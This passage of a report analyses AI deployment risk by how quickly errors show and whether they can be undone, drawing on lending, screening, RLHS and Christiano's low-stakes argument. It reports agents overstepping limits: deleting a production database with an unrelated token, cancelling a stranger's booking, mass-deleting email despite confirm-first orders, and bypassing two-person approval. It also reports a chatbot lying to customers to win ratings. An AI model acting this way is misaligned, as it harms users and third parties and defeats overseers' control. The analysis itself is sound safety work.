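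SENSITIVITY = FOUND AT SCREENING / (FOUND AT SCREENING + INTERVAL CANCERS)

Nobody could calculate the sensitivity until the screening interval had passed. It was 80.5% for radiologists using AI and 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, even in such a large trial.

Interim results had already shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so hospitals could see how much work the system saved well before anyone knew whether it missed more cancers. The final results were good, but in many AI deployments the savings are also visible immediately, before any errors are, which favours early adoption whether or not the system works well.

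Noise makes errors take longer to detect, much as delay does, because people have to wait for more cases. Suppose 5% of jobs turn out badly even when a system works properly, and a fault raises this to 7%. An operator needs about 1,000 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. A system that runs 500 times a day produces that many in two days, but a department that writes 200 memos a year needs five years, plus the time each policy takes to show results.

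Sometimes evidence of an error appears quickly, but not to anyone who can act on it. The company Lovable has an AI agent that builds web applications from plain-language requests. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes an access check that the agent wrote backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nothing in the building and publishing process caught the mistake. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

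This was probably a capability failure, and someone could have found it quickly, perhaps just by opening a private page without logging in. But a stranger who can read other people's records has little reason to report it, and the people in those records can't see that anyone is reading them. An owner who noticed might fix one application, but the others could stay unfixed unless Lovable also learned of the error.

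Wang and colleagues include an older incident in which a Portland woman's Amazon Alexa voice assistant recorded a private conversation and sent it to one of her husband's employees. The couple found out because the employee told them. An outsider also revealed the mistakes in Deloitte's report. An organisation can learn of such errors sooner, and fairly cheaply, by giving outsiders an obvious place to report problems and having someone read the reports.

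Wang and colleagues examined 695 public incidents and found that in 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. They warn that these counts describe what the public record contains, not how often such failures happen. The record also excludes faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### Outcomes that never arrive

A lender who refuses an application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases receive a "label", meaning a known outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example was bail, where a court can see whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released them.

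Cases with no outcome can easily outnumber the others. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses 2012 data from the online lender LendingClub. In that data, the company issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, so 86% of applications have no outcome.

As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to automate small loans (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025). If the software would have rejected someone the loan officers had approved, he could check its decision, because the officers had recorded how the loan turned out. He couldn't do this for people the software would have approved but the officers had refused, because they never received a loan.

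Suppose 1,000 people apply. The officers approve 600, and 30 of them default, which is 5%. The software would approve 550 of those 600, including 20 who defaulted, and another 100 people whom the officers refused. Anywhere from none to all of those 100 might have defaulted. The default rate among the software's 650 approvals is therefore somewhere between 3.1% and 18.5%, which could be better or much worse than the officers' 5%. Collecting ten times as many records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

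Narrowing the range takes an assumption or new information. Mansouri assumes a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases whose records look alike. If 10% of similar approved applicants defaulted, and the odds for refused applicants are between half and twice as high, then between 5 and 18 of the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted. This narrows the software's rate to between 3.9% and 5.9%, which still doesn't show whether it does better than the officers. The factor of two is also a judgement that the loan records cannot confirm.

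Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. It starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm then picks which of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare the two failure rates. This works only if the judges receive similar cases, and it can't evaluate anyone whom even the lenient judges detained.

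A randomised trial can compare loan officers who have AI advice with those who don't. D'Amour explains that it can measure the difference exactly, despite the missing outcomes, if an applicant's repayment depends on receiving the loan and not on how the officer decided. The trial gives only a range for software that would act alone.

The most direct remedy is to obtain some of the hidden outcomes, for instance by approving a few applicants who would otherwise be refused. It helps to choose applicants whose outcomes would be especially informative. Mansouri tested this by hiding known loan repayments and then revealing some of them. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity about a model's worst prediction errors when he chose the most informative cases, compared with 16% when he chose at random.

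Retraining can make an error worse if the model learns only from the cases it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which every accepted case turns out well. Each round of training on those cases moves the model towards the most extreme version of its rule, and it never receives the cases that might contradict that rule.

Medicine has the same problem, called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors often confirm whether a disease is present only in patients they have selected for a definitive test. Women whose mammograms look clear, for example, do not usually have a biopsy. The Swedish researchers could estimate what screening had missed because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, whereas a wrongly refused loan produces no comparable sign of the error.

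When errors are slow to show, or never do, a misaligned system's faults can go unnoticed. For example, a model that processes loan applications might mark incomplete ones as unsuitable instead of asking for the missing document. The lender would see quick decisions and few defaults. D'Amour notes that wrong approvals hurt the lender most directly, while wrong refusals hurt the applicant, so the party that chose the system has the least reason to look for this fault. Similarly, a department will never see the results of policies that a model's memos persuaded it not to try.

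### What people learn from feedback

Advisers who have read hundreds of memos may feel they can spot a bad one. Research on human judgement gives some guidance on when to believe them, though nearly all of it predates language models.

Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in expert judgement, and Gary Klein had spent his studying highly skilled experts. They had expected to disagree, but they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they mostly agreed. Both thought that intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable enough and the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities. According to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, learning them requires enough experience and timely, reliable feedback.

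Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but interviews revealed a set of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The nurses would have learned fairly soon from the test results whether they had been right.

Early in his career, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Users of what-if analysis behaved in much the same way. An adviser's confidence in her reading of a memo is therefore poor evidence that she has read it well.

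Fast feedback can still be misleading. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid by feeling patients' tongues before other symptoms appeared. His diagnoses always proved right because he was spreading the disease with his hands. Hogarth calls an environment "kind" if it gives people plenty of accurate feedback on their judgements, and "wicked" if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. AI systems can create wicked environments too. If a model labels a small business a bad risk and lenders then withdraw their credit, the label may cause the failure it predicted.

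Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases someone learned from with the cases they now have to judge. More experience helps if the two differ only at random, but it might not if they differ systematically. One of their examples of a systematic difference is an employer who never sees how rejected candidates would have performed. This problem, known as selective labels, therefore affects human learners as well as software.

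The memos the adviser learned to judge may differ systematically from the ones she reads now. She learned on memos by colleagues, and a colleague who wrote a clear, well-organised memo had usually read the sources. A model can write just as clearly after reading four evaluations out of eleven. After twenty years of reading colleagues' memos, she may therefore trust clear writing too much when it comes from a model. This explanation extends Hogarth's framework to AI and nobody has tested it on policy advisers, but it is consistent with the radiologists following wrong suggestions despite long experience.

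Delay also makes it harder to learn from one's own actions. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman had people manage a simulated supply chain, known as the beer game, in which orders take time to arrive. Players tended to forget what they had already ordered, so while stocks stayed low they kept ordering more, until far too much arrived. Someone who adjusts a model's instructions every week, when the effects take a month to show, could easily make the same mistake.

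Sterman may have been too pessimistic about whether people can learn to handle such delays. Fu and Gonzalez found that players improved significantly with practice at the same game. But a player can start another game immediately, while the department has only one housing subsidy to learn from every few years.

Postponing feedback even briefly can reduce accuracy. In one experiment in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people learned to sort items into categories. Those who received feedback immediately were right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for those who received it later. The real gap was probably larger, because the researchers excluded 17 people with deferred feedback and only 3 with immediate feedback for not learning the task well enough.

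When people learn little from real outcomes, an organisation can sometimes give them better feedback. In a study by Hogarth and a colleague, people watched simulated outcomes one after another and then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. The planted errors described earlier could help the adviser learn in a similar way if someone told her the same afternoon which altered memos she had missed.

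### Ratings given before the consequences

Delay can also cause misalignment, because people often give the ratings used in training before they know how a model's advice will turn out. They have to guess, and the model can influence the guess. It may get higher ratings by making people optimistic than by helping them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table with the prices and features of three products, but the customer had to ask. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, and could buy one of the three or none. The researchers scored the real benefit as follows:

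- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who paid £500 when a suitable television cost £400 would score 0.8.

The researchers trained some chatbots on ratings given straight after the conversation, which is how reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works. They trained others on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated consequence, such as whether the television actually had 8K resolution. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the consequences and gave the ratings, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

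During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with simulated consequences told the customer the truth. Both chatbots started as the same model and were given the correct table, so the false claim fits the definition of misalignment better than the definition of a capability failure.

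Liang and colleagues then tried two of the trained chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product | 64% | 23% |

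A shop that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. More careful customers wouldn't have helped much either, because they had no access to the table.

The size of the effect probably depends heavily on the set-up. The models were small and are now old, and the ratings used in training came from a language model. The people in the test read prepared answers and couldn't look anything up, whereas a real shopper can check the manufacturer's website. The benefit carried over to new tasks much more clearly than the harm did. On a set of tests for invented facts, the original model scored 0.44, the one trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43, and the one trained with simulated consequences scored 0.50.

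It is less clear how well the remedy would work for policy memos. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated consequences remove the incentive to mislead even when the simulation is inaccurate, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the product information the simulator uses. But an inaccurate simulator would still reward bad advice, such as memos recommending subsidies that it wrongly predicts will lower rents. The simulator could use a table of correct answers for televisions, but no such table exists for an untried subsidy. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

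When a task's consequences are slow to appear, τ is longer, which allows more faulty runs. Developers are also more likely to train on early impressions, and if the result holds more widely, this can raise q and therefore expected loss.

### Early indicators

People rarely have to wait for the final outcome to learn anything, because they can measure an early indicator that usually goes with that outcome. If the adviser predicts in her memo that 2,000 households will apply for the subsidy in the first three months and only 150 do, she has good reason to reread the memo long before any rent figures arrive. This works best if the memo has to include such predictions.

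An early indicator can save a great deal. In the example with 10 faulty runs a day, finding the fault after 10 days instead of 90 would cut the accumulated harm from 40,500 days to 500. But suppose the indicator has only a 60% chance of revealing the fault, which otherwise takes the full 90 days to appear. The expected harm is then

0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 40,500 = 16,500 days

Nearly all of what remains comes from times when the indicator shows nothing wrong, so relaxing the other checks because the indicator looks good would be a mistake.

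An early indicator is also a proxy check, and it can stop working once someone optimises for it. In the shopping experiment, higher immediate ratings from customers went with greater real benefit for the chatbot trained with simulated consequences, but Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the one trained on immediate ratings. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) counts slow feedback among the costs of verification. It predicts that competition will push firms to deploy systems whose output meets measurable proxies but isn't what people intended.

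A model can favour early results over later ones without being retrained. If a housing department tells a model that it judges policies by how many households apply in the first three months, the model may favour schemes that are easy to join over schemes that lower rents. Similarly, a hospital that judged screening software only by the number of cancers it found could come to prefer software that finds more harmless ones. This is one reason it was worth waiting for the data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

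Developers can protect an indicator by keeping it out of the model's training and instructions, and operators can compare it with the final outcome whenever one arrives. They have to repeat this comparison for new models, since an indicator that worked for the old model may not work for the new one. By the time the rent figures come in, the department will probably have changed models several times since the memo, so the figures will be evidence about a system it no longer uses.

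## Whether an error can be undone

Finding an error matters mainly because people can then act on it. What they can do ranges from putting everything back as it was to only apologising.

### Restoring, compensating and correcting

Restoring means bringing back the earlier state, such as by recovering a deleted file from a backup before anyone needs it. Compensating leaves the loss in place and gives the injured person something else, usually money. Correcting fixes the record while the effects of the mistake continue. A newspaper that retracts a false accusation has corrected its archive, but some readers will still believe the accusation.

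In the formula for expected loss, restoration lowers r, the loss that remains after correction, but adds some repair work, c. Somebody has to pay compensation, so if L includes everyone's losses, compensation moves the loss from one person to another without reducing it. Including only the operator's losses would leave out harm to strangers who never claim compensation.

In 42 of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues examined, the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get any meaningful remedy. Even a corrected error may return. In one of the 42 incidents, Microsoft Copilot falsely said a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on. The claim disappeared for three days and then came back, because removing one output had not stopped the system from producing the error.

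Whether an agent's action outside the conversation can be undone depends on what the action left intact. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition while clearing the cache of one project. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found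 one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single command to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, and within nine seconds had deleted the production database, which held the live data, and the backups stored in the same volume.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and the newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

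The data still existed. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Good Morning America (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. He and Railway's chief executive both said it took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Restoring the records could not undo the effects of not having them on Saturday morning.

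It is debatable whether this was misalignment. The agent's instructions banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned it afterwards, the agent wrote that deleting a volume was far worse than such commands and that it should have asked first. It could have asked, which suggests misalignment. But it also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and a wrong guess is closer to a capability failure. The agent's explanation can't settle the matter, because a model's later account of its behaviour may not describe the cause.

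Anyone who classified this deployment by its task would have called it low-risk, because people can normally rebuild a test environment. The task didn't require access to live data. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but the set-up process didn't make that option obvious. Either way, the loss depended on the worst action the agent's permissions allowed, which was much worse than anything the task required.

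Whether a deletion could be undone also depended on how it was made. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions made through its programming interface (API), which the agent used, took effect immediately. A person had run into the same problem eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the Railway customer antjanlaban described trying to remove a duplicate volume through the API and deleting the one with the production data instead. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Given Railway's later account of its off-site copies, this data may also have still existed, but the thread records no recovery.

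Off-site copies don't cover every kind of deletion either. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer who had deleted data inside a database asked Railway for the same help as PocketOS. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because Railway's snapshot protected against the deletion of a whole volume.

Railway has since changed its API to delay all deletions by 48 hours. If the same agent sent the same command during the same task now, PocketOS would have two days to cancel it. Reversibility is therefore like verifiability, in that the task sets the limit and the deployment determines how close people get to it. Nobody can make a recipient forget a confidential email, but changes to a database can be almost fully reversible if somebody keeps a copy where the agent can't reach it.

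### A stranger's place on a waitlist

Andrew Bird used an AI agent to book popular gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act through a person's computer and accounts. It found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation.

*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report in which Bird, who was fourth on the waitlist for a class, asked an AI agent whether he could move to the top. The agent replied that it had tested cancellation on the person in first place, that the test had worked, and that Bird was now third. When Bird asked it to reverse this, the agent reported that it could not restore that person's place, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026).

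In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), Bird asks the agent to move him up, rather than asking whether it could. The difference affects how far the agent exceeded its instructions. In either version, he had not explicitly approved removing another customer, as ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, points out. Most of what is known about the case comes from Bird and the agent's own messages, so the details may not be fully reliable.

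The loss was small but hard to repair, because the person the agent removed from the class had no connection with Bird or his agent and no obvious way to learn what had happened. If the agent had cancelled Bird's own place, he would have known at once and could have decided what to do. Gym staff could perhaps have put the other person back by hand, but only if someone told them in time. Bird writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that he had the agent draft an email to the software provider about the security flaw. Fixing the flaw would protect other members but would not give anyone back a place in that class.

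### What quick discovery can save

People found both errors quickly. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, and Bird's agent told him what it had done. Early discovery shortens τ, the time during which an error keeps doing harm, but it doesn't by itself reduce r. Suppose a fault does £5,000 of permanent damage and costs another £100 a day until someone finds it. Finding it at once instead of after ten days lowers the total loss from £6,000 to £5,000.

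PocketOS also lost a great deal between discovery and repair, a period the formula includes in r. That period lasted at least 30 hours, compared with the ten minutes before Crane raised the alarm. A tested recovery procedure would have reduced the losses far more than a faster alarm.

Speed matters more when the chance to undo something expires. Suppose people take five days on average to notice a missing file, and are equally likely to notice on any given day, however long it has been missing. The chance that they notice within a window of W days is

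1 − e^(−W/5)

When an error can be undone for two days, it is noticed in time in 33% of cases, and with a 14-day window in 94%. Two days is probably plenty for a live database, because customers complain within hours, but far too short for a folder of old photographs. An operator who knows how long a type of error usually takes to show can set the window accordingly.

### When retraining can replace foresight

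If no single error does much harm, people can let a system make mistakes and correct it as they go. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined this condition and called it "low stakes".

A system makes decisions at times 1 to T. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of everything that follows if the system gives output y at time t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference that one output can make to this value. Because Uₜ includes later consequences, ρ is small when later decisions can repair any bad output and large when a single output could destroy the only backup. Let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can use new data to retrain it. Then ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining corrects it.

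The target is a total shortfall, compared with an aligned system, of O(ρk√T), meaning at most some fixed multiple of ρk√T. Suppose a model answers tenants' emails, a bad answer costs at most £10, and 50 answers go out before retraining can take account of any one of them. With a multiple of 1, the target works out as follows.

| Number of answers, T | Most that errors could cost, ρT | Target, ρk√T | Target per answer |
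|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1,000 | £5,000 | £50 |
| 10,000 | £100,000 | £50,000 | £5 |
| 1,000,000 | £10 million | £500,000 | £0.50 |

For the first 100 answers, the target allows more loss than the worst possible result, so it guarantees nothing. It limits losses only once T exceeds k², which is 2,500 here. After that, the average loss per answer keeps falling.

The housing subsidy is far from meeting this condition. If a wrong decision costs up to £100 million and k is 2, the department would have to decide on 40,000 subsidies before the target fell to £1 million per decision.

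When ρk is small, developers can train the model on the decisions that actually arise, without having to anticipate every situation in which it might go wrong. When tenants begin asking about a new law, the model may answer badly for a while, but retraining on those answers improves it before the losses become large. This also requires that the system can't quickly corrupt its own training or take resources out of people's control, because nobody could correct it after that.

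The mathematical argument breaks the total shortfall into one gap for each decision:

gap(t) = Uₜ(aligned output) − Uₜ(actual output)

TOTAL SHORTFALL = gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(T)

Suppose a perfectly aligned system would produce £100 of value. The actual system's first output lowers the best achievable total to £97, and its second lowers it to £95. The gaps of £3 and £2 add up to the full shortfall of £5. No loss is missed or counted twice, because each gap is measured as if the system behaved in an aligned way afterwards. A developer who can measure the gaps can therefore train the system to reduce them one decision at a time.

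Measuring them is the difficult part. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that take years to emerge. He therefore proposes a weaker standard, which requires the system to do as well as an aligned one would, judged by a reasonable estimate made at the time. Low stakes reduce the need for foresight, but this standard still needs a grader who can tell good answers from bad ones. If tenants rate a confident wrong answer above an honest "I don't know", the model will learn to give confident wrong answers, and frequent retraining will make it learn this faster.

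For neural networks, the argument also depends on steps that nobody has proved. The √T comes from a theorem about gradient descent, a method that improves a model through many small adjustments. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, or shaped like a bowl, so the adjustments can't get stuck at a poor solution, but a neural network's loss isn't convex.

Christiano answers that imperfect training would hold back the aligned system as well, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. This works only if an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. The theorem also compares the learner with one fixed model, whereas his aligned model changes over time. He works through only the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to behave in much the same way. He considers these gaps manageable and thinks the main difficulty is choosing a good objective.

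### Small harms that add up

A low-stakes deployment can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand what it was doing, because things could get worse through a thousand steps that each looked acceptable.

In the tenants' email example, no answer costs more than £10, but a million bad ones could cost £10 million. The £500,000 target applies only if retraining works, which it can't if nobody recognises the answers as bad.

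Wang and colleagues describe a small case of accumulated losses. Over three weeks, customers repeatedly persuaded a Claude agent running an office vending business to cut its prices and give away stock. The agent set prices to zero and bought things such as a live fish, and the business went broke. No single giveaway mattered much, but anyone who read the accounts could have seen the trend, so the losses were much easier to catch than the deterioration Christiano has in mind.

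Changes that people can reverse one at a time may be very hard to reverse together. Suppose a council uses a model to revise 1,000 minor planning rules. The council can repeal any one of them. But if the town floods more often ten years later, officials will have to work out which rules contributed, and repealing those rules won't remove the houses built on the flood plain.

### The value of keeping options open

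The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that people who ignore what they might learn later will make too many irreversible decisions. They studied choices such as whether to build on unspoilt land, but the same calculation applies when an agent proposes deleting old files.

Suppose an archive costs £20,000 a year to store, and its owner is deciding what to do with it for the next two years. There is a 30% chance that a court case in the second year will need the archive, in which case it will be worth £100,000. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. The owner will know by the end of the first year whether the case is going ahead.

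| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete the archive now | £0 |
| Keep it for both years whatever happens | −£40,000 + 0.3 × £100,000 = −£10,000 |
| Keep it for one year, then decide | −£20,000 + 0.3 × (£100,000 − £20,000) = £4,000 |

Someone who compares only the first two plans will delete the archive. Waiting is better, because the owner pays for the second year only if the case goes ahead. The chance to use the new information is worth £14,000, the difference between the last two plans. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value.

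With these costs, waiting is better than deleting the archive immediately if the chance of a court case is above 25%, whereas committing to both years is better only if the chance is above 40%. If storage cost £25,000 a year, deleting the archive now would be better even at 30%. Waiting is also worthless if the owner will learn nothing in the meantime.

Railway's 48-hour delay is an option of this kind. Storing a volume for two more days costs very little, and if the volume was important, its owner will probably find out about the deletion in that time. A pilot scheme could do something similar for the housing subsidy. The department would try the subsidy in one town and keep most of its money until it had seen some results, but the rent figures would take years, and tenants elsewhere would get no help in the meantime.

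Keeping options open sometimes means acting. When a patient may have sepsis, a doctor can start antibiotics and stop them if they turn out to be unnecessary, but the patient can die if the doctor waits for certainty. An agent that always delays when unsure could also do irreversible harm.

### Approval before irreversible actions

Operators can also require a person to approve an action before it takes effect. This raises the detection rate, d, which matters most for actions with a large r.

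An approval step would very likely have saved PocketOS's database. Crane hadn't asked the agent to delete anything, so a request that named the production volume would have surprised him. He proposes that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. ASD also recommends that people review and approve what agents do, particularly when an action could affect other users. Bird would presumably have refused to cancel a stranger's reservation, since he tried to reverse the cancellation as soon as he heard about it.

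Requiring approval helps less when the approver is making the same mistake. antjanlaban wanted to delete a volume but chose the wrong one, and might well have confirmed the deletion if prompted. A 48-hour delay would have been more useful, because it protects people from errors they notice only after approving them.

An agent may not follow an instruction to ask before acting. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but Krebs on Security (2026) reports that it began mass-deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and shut down the program, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. If the email service itself had required her approval to delete messages, it would have blocked the deletions whether or not the agent followed her instruction.

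Agents sometimes get past built-in limits too. Amazon normally requires two people to approve changes to its live systems. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed this rule because it inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. The agent decided to delete and recreate an environment, and a cloud service in mainland China was offline for about 13 hours. Designers of such rules need to give agents their own, narrower permissions instead of letting them inherit a person's.

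Approval can also become routine. A user who has an hour a day to review 500 permission requests from an agent has about seven seconds for each. Nearly all the requests will be harmless, so even a rational reviewer has little reason to read them carefully. Extra warnings may not help. Before a fatal crash in 2016, a driver who had used Tesla's Autopilot for months had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged, despite 13 warnings. That was an older and different technology, but like the reviewer, he had seen it work many times.

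Asking less often is a better remedy. If only five of the 500 actions are irreversible and the agent asks about those alone, the user has 12 minutes for each. But the agent is a poor choice to decide which actions are irreversible. The PocketOS agent assumed it was deleting test data, so it might not have flagged the command. Keeping a list of irreversible actions in the tool that carries them out is safer, but the tool may lack context. The gym's booking system treated removing a stranger from a waitlist like any other cancellation. A rule requiring approval for anything that affects another person's account would have covered that case without anyone having to judge how reversible it was.

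The minister already has to approve the housing subsidy before any money goes out. But the minister relies on the same incomplete memo as the adviser, so this second approval adds little protection against the omission. If the adviser attached the log of documents the model had opened, the minister's office could spot the gap before the department spent the money.

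## Combining the features into a classification

A classification needs a rule for deciding which deployments deserve more protection when they are risky in different ways. Errors in a policy memo are hard to spot and slow to show up, but the department can change the policy later. An agent that overwrites a customer's record does immediate and perhaps permanent damage, although someone usually notices quickly. Existing schemes multiply scores, add points, apply fixed rules, or ignore the task and classify deployments by what the AI system has permission to do. These methods can rank the same deployments differently.

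### Three deployments in dollars

The formula for expected loss, L = N q [c + (1 − d)(h τ + r)], can be used to compare deployments. Suppose an organisation has three deployments, each with 1,000 runs a year (N). In all three, 2% of runs are misaligned (q) and each misaligned run costs $100 to correct (c). The figures here and in the table are invented.

| Deployment | Detection rate, d | Days until discovery, τ | Loss per day, h | Lasting damage, r | Expected loss, L |
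|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patches | 0.9 | 2 | $50 | $0 | $2,200 |
| Policy memos | 0.4 | 180 | $50 | $1,000 | $122,000 |
| Agent editing customer records | 0.6 | near 0 | any | $20,000 | $162,000 |

Each deployment has 20 misaligned runs, which cost $2,000 to correct. Twelve of the 20 faulty memos get past the checks. Each does $50 of harm a day for 180 days and leaves another $1,000 of damage, so together they add $120,000. Only 8 faulty edits to customer records get through, but each costs $20,000, so they add $160,000.

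Changing one figure can rearrange the list.

| Change | New expected loss |
|---|---|
| People discover faulty memos after 30 days instead of 180 | $32,000 |
| Backups cut the lasting damage to a customer record to $1,000 | $10,000 |
| The model misbehaves on 6% of memos instead of 2% | $366,000 |

With q at 6%, the memos rank first. If models misbehave more on work that is hard to grade, a classification that assumes the same q everywhere could rank such work too low, and here it would underestimate the memos' loss by two-thirds.

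Much smaller changes would also reverse the top two. The memos overtake the customer records if q for memos is 2.7%, or if their faults take 250 days to surface. Few organisations could estimate either figure that precisely. The loss from the code patches would be only $4,000 even if nobody checked them. The formula is therefore better at separating the code patches from the other two than at ranking those two.

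The classification also shows what to fix in each deployment, which a shared label of "high risk" would not. Backups would save $152,000 on the customer records but do nothing for the memos, where earlier discovery would save $90,000.

### Multiplying scores

Organisations often lack dollar figures, so they use scores. Engineers have long used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which possible faults in a product to tackle first. A team rates each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (a high score means checks are unlikely to catch it), then multiplies the three scores.

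| Deployment | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code patches | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | $2,200 |
| Policy memos | 5 | 4 | 8 | 160 | $122,000 |
| Agent editing customer records | 9 | 4 | 4 | 144 | $162,000 |

Each score looks reasonable, yet the product puts the memos ahead of the customer records.

Expected loss is roughly frequency times miss rate times cost, so multiplying makes sense in principle, but the scores are ranks, not amounts. A detection score of 8 means a fault is harder to catch than one with a score of 4, not that it is twice as likely to escape. In the example, faulty memos are only 1.5 times as likely to escape as faulty edits (60% versus 40%). An escaped edit costs twice as much as an escaped memo, but severity scores of 9 and 5 make it only 1.8 times as bad. Together, these distortions reverse the order of memos and edits.

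The distortion is larger for the code patches. An escaped fault costs $10,000 in a memo and $100 in a code patch, which is 100 times as much, but the memo's severity score of 5 is only 2.5 times the code patch's score of 2.

Scores work better if each point stands for a fixed multiple, but then the team has to add them. If each point of severity means ten times the cost, the code patches score 2, the memos 4 and the customer records 4.3. On the same scale, their escape rates of 10%, 60% and 40% become −1, −0.2 and −0.4. The totals are 1, 3.8 and 3.9, which puts the three in the right order.

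Small disagreements about a score can also change the ranking. If the team gives the memos a 7 for detection instead of an 8, their product falls to 140 and the customer records come first. Very different faults can have the same product. A rare fault that could kill someone (10 × 1 × 4) scores 40, the same as a common nuisance (2 × 5 × 4). In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint handbook replaced the product with a table that gives most weight to severity.

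FMEA has no separate score for feedback delay or reversibility, so the team has to include both in the severity score. But it makes people list the ways the work could go wrong, and that list may be more useful than the numbers they get by multiplying the scores.

### Adding points

Canada's federal departments must complete a questionnaire when they use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

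| Area | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Data | 55 |
| Impact, including reversibility and duration | 52 |
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Decision | 8 |

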